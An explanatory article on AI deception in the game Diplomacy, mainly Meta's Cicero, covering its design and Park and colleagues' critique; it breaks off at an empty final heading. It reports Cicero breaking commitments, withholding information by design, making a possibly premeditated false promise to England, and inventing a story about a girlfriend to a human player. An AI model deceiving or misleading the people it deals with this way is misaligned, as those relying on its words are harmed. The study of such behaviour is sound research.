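# Honesty and Deception by AI Agents in Diplomacy and Bargaining

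## The game of Diplomacy and the ways a negotiator can mislead

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power in the years before the First World War, bargain in private and then move armies and fleets to take territory. Computer scientists have written programs to play it since the 1980s, and it is now a common setting for studying whether AI agents (programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal) negotiate honestly. Much of the present argument dates from 2022, when Meta presented Cicero, an agent that reached human-level play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero as largely honest with its partners. Other researchers dispute that description, and general-purpose language models have since bluffed and broken promises, both in Diplomacy and in bargaining games.

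Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. He took part of the idea from the card game Hearts, which he and his friends enjoyed most when the other players joined forces against the leader. Calhamer recalled in *The Invention of Diplomacy* (1974) that the freedom to lie came in "almost incidentally". Allowing lies was realistic, and a rule requiring players to honor their alliances would have brought contract law into the game.

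### The rules that make talk matter

Players go by the names of their countries: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a country may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each center it controls, so a country that captures a center usually gains a unit. A year has two turns, Spring and Fall, and centers change owners only after the Fall turn. Whoever then controls 18 centers wins alone, which players call a solo.

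All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a province. A unit therefore cannot dislodge another without support from a nearby unit, which gives up its own move that turn to add its strength to the attack. The supporting unit may belong to another player. Each country starts with three units (Russia has four) and faces eighteen or nineteen others, so support from other players matters a great deal. Under Calhamer's design, no player can win without help, according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020).

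Players arrange that help in a negotiation period before every turn, which lasts 30 minutes at the start of the game and 15 minutes afterwards. They can leave the room in twos and threes, spread rumors and even sign documents, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Economists call such messages, which are also free to send, cheap talk. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all the players reveal their orders at once, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before writing their own orders. In one of the rulebook's diagrams, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia but then orders it to stay, and the German army and fleet whose moves depended on that space both end up stuck. The only chance event in the game is the draw for countries, so bad luck never explains an ally's failure to make a promised move.

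Experienced players often combine to stop the leader, so solos are hard to get and draws are common. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes two usual ways to score a draw. Under draw-size scoring, all the survivors split the win equally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, each player's share is the square of their center count divided by the sum of all players' squares. The choice affects how much a player can gain from betrayal. Suppose three survivors have 14, 12 and 8 centers, and the leader turns on the second player and seizes two centers before the game ends in a draw. The leader's share stays at a third under draw-size scoring but rises from about 49 percent to 61 percent under sum-of-squares scoring. Some games stop instead at a fixed turn or hour, and the player with the most centers wins.

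Full-press Diplomacy lets players negotiate freely in private. No-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, allows no messages, though players can still signal through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) gives the examples of proposing an alliance by ordering support for a neighbor's unit and declaring war by massing units on a border. Other versions allow limited talk. In Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 contest among language models, each power may send up to five messages, private or public, before writing its orders. Apart from the messages, full-press and no-press play are exactly the same game, as Kramár, Eccles and colleagues stress in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), so talk can affect the result only by changing someone's orders.

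### A promise about Sweden

Here is an example of how this happens, adapted from one used to define terms in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). In Fall, Russia has a fleet in Sweden, a supply center. Germany has a fleet next door in the Skagerrak, the water between Denmark and Norway, and England has one in Norway. England writes to Germany: "Go for Sweden. I'll support you."

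If England keeps the promise, Germany attacks with a strength of two against Russia's one. The German fleet enters Sweden, and the Russian fleet has to retreat or disband. Germany gains a center, and Russia loses one.

If England breaks its promise and orders the Norwegian fleet to stay where it is, Germany attacks with one unit against one. The attack fails, Russia keeps Sweden, and Germany has wasted its turn. England can do more harm if it has a second fleet in the North Sea, by sending that fleet into the Skagerrak with support from Norway. The German fleet fails to enter Sweden and then faces an attack of two with a strength of one, so England drives it out. A German fleet in Denmark could not have saved it, because the rules allow no defensive support for a unit that has orders to move. Had Germany distrusted England, it could have held its position with support from Denmark, and the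 attack would have failed, two against two. The promise led Germany to write the one order that left its fleet exposed. Players call such a surprise attack on an ally a stab.

The remaining possibility is that England never meant to help. Its orders would be the same as for the broken promise. The two cases differ in what England was planning when it wrote the message, which the orders do not record.

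### Lies, broken commitments, withholding and bluffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out four conditions in the traditional definition of a lie. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. England lies to Germany if it writes "I'll support you" while planning to do nothing and hoping Germany will believe the message. The lie is complete once England sends the message, even if Russia then annoys England so much that it gives the support after all and Germany takes Sweden. The encyclopedia describes a similar case from Sartre, in which a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead his captors, and the comrade turns out to be there. England could also lie without making a promise, for example by inventing a story that Russia is about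 to leave Sweden. If England had heard that story from Russia and believed it, passing it on would be an honest mistake.

A broken commitment is a move that a player promised or agreed to and then did not make. A player can break a commitment without lying. England may intend to support Germany, learn just before the deadline that France is heading for the North Sea, and send its fleet in Norway there to block France without having time to warn anyone. It may also break its promise by writing the wrong order, since the rules hold players to a mistaken order if it is legal. Players can therefore use "I wrote it down wrong, sorry" as an excuse, which Wongkamjan and colleagues observe can itself be a lie to cover up a deliberate breach.

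Sources differ on whether a player who makes a sincere promise and later changes plans has deceived the listener. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception, even without deceptive intent, because the listener goes on relying on a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers reserve "deceive" for intentional acts. The narrower usage is safer for interpreting experiments on AI agents, because most of them count broken promises, and a reader can infer little from that count about what the agent was planning when it made them.

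Withholding means staying silent, or leaving something out, because the truth would hurt the negotiator's interests. Suppose England has promised that its fleet in Norway will support Germany's attack on Sweden. Russia then tells England that its army in St. Petersburg will attack Norway this turn. The Russian attack will not capture Norway, but it will cancel the fleet's support. England orders the support as promised but doesn't warn Germany, and the German attack fails. England has not lied or broken its promise, but Germany is no better off than if England had done both.

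A true statement can also mislead. Germany asks for help with Sweden, and England replies, "I want Russia out of Scandinavia as much as you do." This is true, but England doesn't plan to help this turn and hopes Germany will take the reply as a yes. Philosophers call this a palter. It is not a lie on the traditional definition, though it deceives if it succeeds, and it belongs with withholding because England misleads Germany by what it leaves out. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue. Searching for false statements or comparing promises with orders would not catch them.

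A bluff is a false signal about one's strength, alternatives, valuation or readiness to act. It can also be a lie, as when England falsely tells Germany that France has offered England Belgium for keeping its fleet at home, so that Germany will offer something for English support. But England could also bluff by moving a fleet into the Barents Sea, beside St. Petersburg, only to frighten Russia into pulling units back. In that case England has made no statement, so it has neither lied nor made a promise it could break.

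Whether bluffs in ordinary bargaining are lies is disputed. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) describes a seller who says $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price for a house but would accept $80,000. Standard definitions count this as a lie, but Carson argues that it typically is not one. A possible reason is that a negotiator who states a final price may not be vouching that the statement is true, and the other side knows this.

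### Why researchers chose Diplomacy

Most of this research uses two techniques, language models and reinforcement learning. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes messages by predicting one small piece of text at a time. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. In self-play, the program practices against copies of itself.

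Self-play suits two-player games such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that for finite games of this kind, certain self-play methods find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Conversation has no value in these games, because telling the opponent anything useful would hurt the speaker, so the opponent has no reason to listen. Poker players often bluff, but through their bets, and even a full table offers them few chances to cooperate.

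Diplomacy also has only one winner, but any two neighbors can gain together at the expense of the other five players. Players can therefore benefit from sending messages and from believing them. Cooperation also makes the game harder to learn through self-play, because copies of a program may settle on habits that human allies do not share. Bakhtin and colleagues saw this problem even without dialogue, when a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several humans.

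Diplomacy also appeals to researchers because each turn leaves a record of moves that they can compare with the players' messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained software to translate messages into moves, so that "I'll support you into Sweden" becomes a specific order for the fleet in Norway. If that order is missing from the player's final orders, the software reports a broken commitment. To better gauge intentions, they also asked human players to enter their planned moves before negotiating and to mark each message they sent as true or false. They could read Cicero's planned moves from the program's logs.

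The checking is far from perfect. Of the 8,878 utterances that the team annotated by hand, 4,412 implied no move (for example, "Lemme think about your idea"). Only about half of the broken commitments that the software reported were real, and it missed roughly three in ten of those that occurred. It also cannot test a vague promise of alliance, which names no move. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) instead uses two instances of the language model GPT-4o to judge whether players kept their promises. That may capture looser wording, but it still only counts broken commitments, some of which could be honest changes of plan.

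A record of wins does not show whether honesty helps a negotiator, because a brilliant tactician may win despite telling the truth or despite a reputation for lying. Kramár and colleagues isolated the effect of one kind of conduct, keeping agreements. They gave their agents the same underlying strategy for choosing moves, but some always kept their agreements and others were free to ignore them. Any difference in how often they won then came from how they treated agreements. The agents exchanged formal contracts and never wrote a sentence, so the experiment covers broken commitments but not false stories, silences or bluffs. It is harder to arrange a similar comparison for negotiation in ordinary language, which would test whether an agent that tells the truth does better or worse than an equally skilled one that does not.

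## Meta's case that Cicero won while being honest

From August to October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in an online Diplomacy league without telling the human players it was a program. Cicero finished near the top. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, and say they achieved Cicero's result by making its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

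Meta also made the claim more strongly in a promotional video, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, which described Cicero as "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, tweeted that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind...", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. So Lewis denied that Cicero lies but conceded that it breaks commitments.

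### Why honesty might win

The team's reason is that strong human players seldom lie. Its Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, wrote in a December 2022 question-and-answer session that the best players lie "very infrequently because it destroys the trust they've built with other players". Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player and a co-author of the paper, wrote in the same session that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. He explained that its messages reflected its plans when it sent them, but that it changed those plans later.

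Goff made the fullest case in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. The human games used for training were full of lies, which the language model had to overcome before Cicero could play well. As Cicero became more truthful, it also became more likely to warn players that it was about to attack them. Goff said that performance was better even when Cicero "just straight out said it was attacking when it was attacking", though this had looked like a serious weakness. Goff does the same as a player, because someone who admits to an attack is easier to believe later when they promise not to attack. Revealing the exact moves also does little harm, because a player under attack has no idea whether to trust what the attacker says.

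This is a plausible account from someone who watched Cicero develop, but Goff gave no scores for the more and less truthful versions. Goff also said that Cicero "learnt" that lies are a poor strategy. However, its reinforcement learning took place in games without messages, where it could not have discovered anything about lying. Its honesty came mostly from the team's decisions about how to train the language model and what inputs to give it during play.

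### How Cicero learned to match words to moves

Cicero's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model was first trained on internet text, and the team then trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games played on webDiplomacy.net. It learned to predict a player's next message from the conversations so far, the board, past orders and the player's rating. A model trained only this way would copy human promises, including the false ones, and nothing would connect its promises to its moves.

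The team made that connection through what they call an intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. The model was trained on human messages, each paired with an intent, and learned which words go with which moves. During play, a separate planning program supplies the intent. In an example from Meta (2022), Cicero is playing France, and the plan is for England to support France's move into Burgundy. The model might then write to England, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

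The human players had never recorded their intents, and their actual orders would have been a poor substitute. In the earlier example, England promised to support a German attack on Sweden. If England had then ordered its fleet in Norway to hold, and the team had labeled the message "I'll support you" with that order, the model would have learned that a player who plans to hold says "I'll support you". It would then have tended to lie whenever the planner chose to hold.

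To get better labels, the team trained another model to predict a player's orders from the conversation, using only turns in which the players seemed to have been truthful. The lie detector that picked out these turns appears in Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. It gives each turn a lie score:

L(s_t, D_t) = max over i, j of Σ_{m ∈ M} P_{i→j}(m | s_{t+1}, D_t)

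Here s_t is the state of the game in turn t, D_t is that turn's dialogue, and M is a set of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn". P is a dialogue model's probability that player i would send accusation m to player j at the start of the next turn. The score is the highest sum of these probabilities for any pair of players. The team removed the 5 percent of turns with the highest scores.

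Meta's researchers then used the order-predicting model to label every message. They gave it the conversation up to that message, followed by two invented lines in which the players told each other "I've entered those orders." The label was therefore a prediction of what the players would do if the talk ended there and both meant what they had said. In a test on 194 messages, 97 percent of the predictions included the orders described in the message, compared with 77 percent for a basic version. Removing the suspicious turns accounted for the last four points of the improvement.

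The lies stayed in the language model's training data. England's false "I'll support you" now had a label saying that the Norwegian fleet would support the attack, so the model could learn from a liar's words what an honest player would say. But the method works only for statements about moves. If England had invented a story about what France said, no label would have corrected it, and the lie detector would probably have missed it unless Germany was likely to find out and complain.

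### How the planner chooses a move

Before Cicero writes a message, its planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses orders for Cicero's units. Those orders go into the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues say that basing messages on the move Cicero plans to make "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", at the risk of revealing an attack to its target.

The intent also needs a move for the other player. The planner starts with moves that the partner is likely to make or would benefit from, and that a human might plausibly propose at that point. It then picks the one that is best for Cicero. Cicero's suggestions therefore often help its partners too.

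If Cicero had predicted the other players by imitation alone, anyone could have steered it with a false message. In one position, a model trained to imitate humans gave a probability of about 94 percent that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85 percent probability to a convoy to Belgium. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model treated the thanks as evidence of one.

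The planner avoids this with an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that players want a good result but also tend to act as humans usually do in their situation. Each player i tries to maximize

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π_i is the player's policy, which gives a probability for each set of orders the player might write. π_−i stands for the policies of everyone else.
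- u_i is the score the player can expect from these policies, on a scale where all the players' scores in a game add up to 1.
- τ_i is the anchor policy, a prediction of what a human would do given the board and the conversation.
- D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the player's policy departs from the anchor. It is the sum, over all sets of orders a, of π_i(a) log(π_i(a)/τ_i(a)). It equals zero if the policies are identical and grows when the player favors orders that humans would rarely choose.
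- λ sets how much the departure costs. If λ is large, the player acts much like a typical human. If it is small, the player goes for the best score.

If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each set of orders a probability proportional to τ_i(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score from those orders. Suppose England has promised Germany support, and the anchor gives a 90 percent chance that England will keep the promise and a 10 percent chance that it will attack instead. If attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.05, the predicted chance of an attack is about 15 percent with λ at 0.1 and 94 percent with λ at 0.01.

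The policies depend on one another, so piKL updates them over many rounds. Cicero runs piKL separately with each of the other players because their conversations are private. It uses values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, before some adjustments, to allow for both partners who stick closely to their word and opportunists. In effect, it estimates whether the sender of a message would gain much by doing something other than what they said, and it never classifies the message itself as true or false.

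Cicero then chooses its own orders by a similar rule. It picks the orders a_i with the highest value of

u_i(a_i, π_−i) + λ log τ_i(a_i)

with λ set at only 0.003. According to Brown and colleagues, this is enough to make Cicero prefer moves that fit its dialogue when several moves have similar predicted values.

The anchor therefore gives Cicero only a weak incentive to keep a promise. Suppose Cicero is playing England in the example above, and the anchor again assigns a probability of 90 percent to keeping the promise and 10 percent to attacking. Keeping the promise then has an advantage of 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.007. Cicero would attack if the planner estimated that attacking would raise its score by more than 0.7 percentage points. An average player scores about 14 percent. Even if the anchor assigned 99 percent to keeping the promise, an estimated gain of 1.4 points would be enough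 for Cicero to attack.

### How the filters treat truth

Cicero generates several candidate messages and discards many of them. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in the league they rejected about 53 percent of the messages they checked. Two other filters relate more directly to honesty.

The intent-correspondence filter is meant to reject messages that contradict Cicero's plan. It uses a model that predicts orders from dialogue to estimate the probability of Cicero's planned orders with and without the candidate message, and rejects the message if it lowers that probability by more than 0.005. For example, if Cicero plans to hold in Norway, the message "I'll support you" should lower the predicted probability of holding. The filter checks only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so a false promise about next year can pass.

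The value filter is meant to catch messages that are true but could hurt Cicero's position. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player should not honestly announce a plan to play Rock. The filter predicts how the recipient would move after reading each of eight candidate messages, then estimates Cicero's score if it carries out its plan against those moves. In about 15 percent of cases, the estimates differ enough that the filter removes the three lowest-scoring messages, and Cicero picks at random from the rest. When experts compared kept and removed messages and had a preference, they chose the kept ones 62 percent of the time.

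The value filter makes Cicero withhold information by design. Goff told Vice that Cicero had learned "on its own" not to volunteer information, though it would usually answer a specific question honestly. The filter must account for at least some of that reticence. The filter also doesn't measure truthfulness. If Cicero is about to attack France, a friendly remark about Italy could score well because it leaves France unprepared. The remark might be true, and it would also pass the intent-correspondence filter. Critics who later read Cicero's transcripts found both silence toward players it was about to attack and outright deception.

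### How often messages contradicted the plan

Expert players rated the language model's unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They found 21 messages inconsistent with the plan when the model wrote without intents, and nine, or about 7 percent, when it wrote with them. The experts co-authored the paper, but they did not know which version had written each message.

In a separate test, the intent-correspondence filter caught 65 percent of contradictory messages and removed 24 percent of messages overall. About 7 of every 100 unfiltered messages contradict the plan, and the filter misses about 2.5 of them. Since it lets through 76 messages in all, a rough estimate is that 3 percent of the messages Cicero sends would contradict its plan. That would be roughly 170 of the 5,277 messages it sent in the league, or four per game.

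The rates come from different test sets, so the estimate could easily be off. The experts chose the 126 situations because they were interesting, so these may have been harder than usual. The filter's test used 1,013 messages from games played by an early version of Cicero, and only 20 of these, about 2 percent, contradicted the plan. Starting from that rate gives a final figure of around 1 percent. The nonsense classifiers may also have caught some contradictions that the other filter missed.

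Either figure supports describing Cicero as "largely honest" at the moment it sends a message. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found Cicero less deceptive than human players, though also less persuasive. Some of the remaining contradictions were probably language model errors that served no purpose. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later told Italy that it was "not a fan" of that move.

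### Where the design leaves honesty unsecured

The estimate does not cover promises that Cicero meant when it made them but later broke. Cicero recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one, whatever it said earlier. Suppose it is playing England and sincerely promises Germany support in Sweden. A message from France then makes the planner prefer to send the Norwegian fleet elsewhere. Germany cannot know this, and Cicero has no procedure for telling it. The program that decides when to send messages takes the board and the conversations as input, but not Cicero's intents. The team added some rules to make Cicero write more often, for example when its initial plan for the turn involved cooperating with a player, but none of them prompts a message when Cicero drops a promise.

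*We need to talk about Cicero* argues that this makes "changes its mind" a very loose standard, because Cicero could promise support, drop the plan a moment later and still satisfy Lewis's description. The essay contrasts two people who back out of sharing an apartment. One gets an unexpected job offer in another town, while the other had already signed for a different apartment but kept pretending the plan was on. An agent that can revise its plans every few seconds may look like the second person even if each of its messages was sincere.

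The essay goes too far in suggesting that Cicero "gamed" the rule. Cicero's reinforcement learning involved no messages, so it had no chance to learn how to exploit a rule about them. But its partners still had reason to be wary, because a promise from Cicero reflected its plan at that moment and was only a weak assurance of what it would do.

Time pressure could also cause Cicero's messages to differ from its current plan. The league allowed only five minutes for each negotiation, and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message. The team therefore used a separate machine for each conversation, plus one to update Cicero's orders. A new message from France would not interrupt the machine writing to Germany, so Germany could receive a message based on an outdated plan. The machines also planned independently using random samples, so two of them could in principle have been working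 from different plans at the same time.

Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to a plan. The planner chose moves only for the current turn. To save time, and because the future was so uncertain, the team took the intents for later moves from a model that imitates humans. That model had learned to predict the labels on human messages, and those labels described what players said they would do. When Cicero promised to help next spring, it was imitating the promises people make in such situations, including ones they did not intend to keep. Its intents extended only to the next movement turn, so it could promise a lasting alliance without having any plan for one.

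Cicero's intents covered only its own moves and its partner's, which left out much of what negotiators talk about, such as their reasons and what other players have said. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's control over explanations and over revealing information strategically. The language model also invented details about its personal life and earlier games, because people often chat about these things. The team blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", but a blocklist can't check whether a statement is true.

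The last gap concerns the team's own argument that lying is a bad strategy because it destroys trust. Goff may be right that honesty works better in the long run, but Cicero's planner did not consider how its words would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It valued future positions using the board and recent orders, without the conversations. If Cicero broke a promise and the other player sent an angry message, Cicero could take the anger into account when predicting the next turn, but it could not weigh that anger when deciding whether to break the promise.

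### What the league result can show

Cicero played 40 games against 82 human opponents between August 19 and October 13, 2022. The games ended after eight game years and used sum-of-squares scoring. Cicero's mean score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents and 14.3 percent for an equal share among seven players. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. In the supplement's table of scores, it is fourth in that group and second of the 19 who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament held within the league.

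This is strong evidence that Cicero could beat typical league players at a fast version of the game. It is less clear how good those players were. One opponent, Specialist-Regret241, wrote on Reddit that the players varied widely in skill and that none seemed to be among the very best, although some people who had helped test Cicero were "pretty good".

The result also shows that an agent can win often at Diplomacy, which many people think of as a game of betrayal, without relying on systematic lying. But it does not show that honesty helped Cicero win, because Meta did not enter a version that used the same planner and lied when lying seemed useful. Such a version might have scored lower or higher than Cicero did.

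In the Reddit session, MetaAI_Official wrote that the team had not tested a language model without intents, or an agent without dialogue, against humans either. The team expected such agents to frustrate people, who would then refuse to cooperate and would quickly realize they were playing a machine.

The league was also an unusual place to test whether trust helps a player. Players could not see one another's usernames, so they could not carry a reputation for lying or honesty into the next game. Any benefit from honesty had to come within a single game of about two hours. Everyone also knew when the game would end, which gave players little reason to protect an alliance in the final turn. If honesty helped Cicero here, it might help more among players who meet repeatedly, but the league did not test that.

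The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a set of simulated games in which Brown and colleagues tested one version of Cicero at a time against six agents that imitated human play, with 280 games per version. The standard Cicero scored 32.0 percent, while a version without intents or message filters scored 35.5 percent. Taken at face value, this suggests that tying messages to plans did not raise Cicero's score and may have lowered it.

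The team warns against reading much into this test. The imitation agents had learned from human games that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they favored whoever wrote to them most. Removing the filters let Cicero send more messages. When the team made the standard version about four times as talkative, its score rose to 50.4 percent. Extra messages had much less influence on copies of Cicero, and against six of them the version without intents scored 14.5 percent, almost exactly an equal one-seventh share.

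## The case that Cicero deceived its allies

Critics who read the transcripts of Cicero's games judged it much more harshly than Meta did. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) write that Cicero "turned out to be an expert liar" despite Meta's efforts to make it honest. They accuse it of breaking agreements, telling bald-faced lies and planning a betrayal in advance. Cicero is the first example in their survey of deception in AI systems, which ranges from poker programs to chatbots. They take it as a warning that even people who try to build an honest system can end up with one that deceives.

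### Deception without intention

Park and colleagues say that an AI system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs in others while pursuing some result other than the truth. *AI deception* (2024), the version published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024, keeps this definition. The traditional definition of a lie requires that the speaker believe the statement is false and intend the listener to believe it. Park and colleagues leave out both conditions so that their charge doesn't depend on whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, which researchers dispute. They look instead for regular patterns of behavior that people would call deceptive in a human.

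In an appendix, they argue that some AI systems may well have beliefs. They draw on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, regardless of what the system is made of. But they think the charge of deception holds even on more skeptical views. For example, some researchers hold that a language model only ever plays roles. It can still play a deceptive one, and the person reading its messages still ends up with a false belief.

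The survey defines deception broadly enough to include language models that repeat the misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because it counts imitating human text as an outcome other than the truth. An agent could deceive in this sense merely by talking like the people it learned from. But the definition requires a systematic pattern, so a single false message is not enough to show deception.

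Researchers can also test Cicero for deception more strictly than they can test most language models, because it had an explicit plan whenever it wrote a message. A message about its own moves that contradicted its plan at that moment is about as close to a lie as a program without clear beliefs can come. If the message matched the plan but Cicero later did something else, it broke a commitment.

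Park and colleagues count both as failures of honesty. They say that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and that the speaker must then keep it. The second requirement is strict, since a player who warns an ally in time that a deal is off has misled nobody. But Cicero had no procedure for giving such warnings, so this objection does little to defend it.

### The promise to defend the North Sea

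In the most serious example, game 438141, Cicero played France against human opponents. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, from which a fleet can attack London and Edinburgh. It then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that England was counting on French support and that France and Germany were ready to attack.

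Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot have just changed its mind, because it made the promise after planning the attack. The order of events makes an innocent explanation harder. If Cicero had made the promise first and conspired later, one change of plan would explain both. Here the plan would have had to change twice, from attacking England to defending it and back again, each time just as Cicero switched from one conversation to the other.

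Cicero was promising to help both the attacker and the defender, but it is possible, though unlikely, that each message matched a plan. Cicero replanned with every message, and the separate machines writing to England and Germany may have been working from different plans.

A generation error is at least as plausible. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that a hostile plan sometimes gave the language model an input unlike those in its training data, because humans rarely tell a target honestly that they are about to attack. The model therefore had the fewest relevant examples when Cicero was planning to attack the player it was writing to, and it may have defaulted to the friendly messages people usually send. The filter for messages that contradicted the plan missed about a third of them, and the filter for messages that would hurt Cicero's position was unlikely to stop a reassuring one. If this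 is right, Cicero's errors would have tended to falsely reassure the players it was about to attack, although nobody designed it to do that.

The evidence that Cicero plotted the betrayal is weaker. Park and colleagues say Cicero built a fake alliance to trick a player into leaving themselves undefended. But Cicero's planner chose orders for one turn at a time and did not account for how messages would affect a relationship later.

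A record of what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England would show whether the promise was a lie. Park and colleagues cite no such record and argue from the messages alone. The messages show that Cicero gave England a false belief and then told Germany what England believed. A human player who did this would find it hard to deny deceiving England.

### Two abandoned agreements

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Here the agreement came first, so a single change of plan is enough to explain what happened. Park and colleagues call it a betrayal, and if Cicero went through with the attack, it also broke a commitment. If it gave England no warning, as one would expect from its design, it withheld information too.

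Cicero's design made such agreements fragile. Players usually mean a demilitarized zone to last several turns, but Cicero's promises about later turns only imitated human ones. It may therefore have agreed to the zone because people in its position usually agree, without planning to respect it after that turn.

Park and colleagues take another example from Belfield (2022). Cicero, playing Austria, had a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia but attacked Russia. The human asked why and said Cicero was now obviously a threat to everyone. Cicero replied that, "to be honest", it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

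The attack broke Cicero's commitment, but a changed plan could easily explain it, and nothing in the exchange shows that Cicero was insincere when it made the agreement. The excuse is harder to classify. It could be true, because the planner estimated what each player could gain from different moves and may well have predicted a Russian attack. But the language model received only the planned moves, not the planner's reasons for them. It wrote the kind of explanation a human would give, which could have been correct only by chance.

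Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, said in an answer on the MetaAI_Official account that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score", with a penalty for straying too far from humanlike play. So it attacked Russia because its planner predicted that the attack would raise its score, whether or not the risk of betrayal entered into the calculation.

### The girlfriend on the phone

Cicero's servers once went down for ten minutes during a game. When it returned, a human player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, another of its developers, made the exchange public in 2022. Park and colleagues call the answer a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it more as an apparent human.

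The answer was an invented fact unrelated to any plan, so a change of plan could not excuse it. It probably came from imitating people. The language model's inputs covered the conversations, the board and the players' orders but not the state of Cicero's servers, so it had no way to give the true reason. It produced the sort of reply people give when asked where they have been. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers who later studied Cicero, describes its messages in general as "things a Diplomacy player has said before" and adds that they don't reflect what Cicero is doing. That second claim is too sweeping for messages about its moves, most of which matched its plans, but it fits this answer well.

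In their appendix, Park and colleagues go further, saying that Cicero mentioned a girlfriend in order to build trust and win the game. Cicero's design gives little support to this. Its value filter favored messages that would help Cicero's score, but only by influencing the other player's next orders, and a remark about a phone call would hardly change those. The remark can still count as deception under their definition, which covers imitation. It was probably not the only such remark, since the model was prone to inventing personal details.

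### Meta's replies

Meta gave its main defense before the charge was made. In the Reddit session of December 2022, the MetaAI_Official account conceded that Cicero does not always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but said that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, the expert player on the team, agreed.

This is a good answer to the demilitarized zone and the attack on Russia, but a strained one to the North Sea promise, and it doesn't address the claim about a girlfriend. It also has to be reconciled with Meta's own paper, in which Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. They treat these messages as mistakes, and suspect that the mistakes didn't make opponents suspicious because the games were fast and humans sometimes make similar ones. Goff may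 therefore be right that Cicero only "lied" by accident, but an accidental falsehood can harm an ally just as much as a deliberate one.

Park and colleagues are not always fair to Meta. They quote Mike Lewis's tweet that Cicero would never intentionally backstab as if it meant Cicero would never attack an ally, but Lewis went on to say that Cicero sometimes changes its mind. They also write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but the language model that wrote its messages learned from human games that included lies. This makes Cicero's falsehoods less surprising than they suggest.

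Meta responded to the charge in May 2024 in a statement to Agence France-Presse, which the Taipei Times (2024) published. Meta did not contest the examples, but said that Cicero was "purely a research project" whose models could only play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products.

That reply addresses how much harm Cicero could do, but Park and colleagues mainly want to draw a lesson about other systems. Whether they can depends on why Cicero misled people. Cicero's reinforcement learning took place without messages, so it could not have learned there that lying wins games. If it had, the same could happen to any agent trained to win negotiations. The narrower lesson is that Cicero's developers worked hard to make each message match Cicero's plan at the time, but left much of what people ordinarily mean by honesty to a model that imitated human players.

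### Silence, then a false excuse

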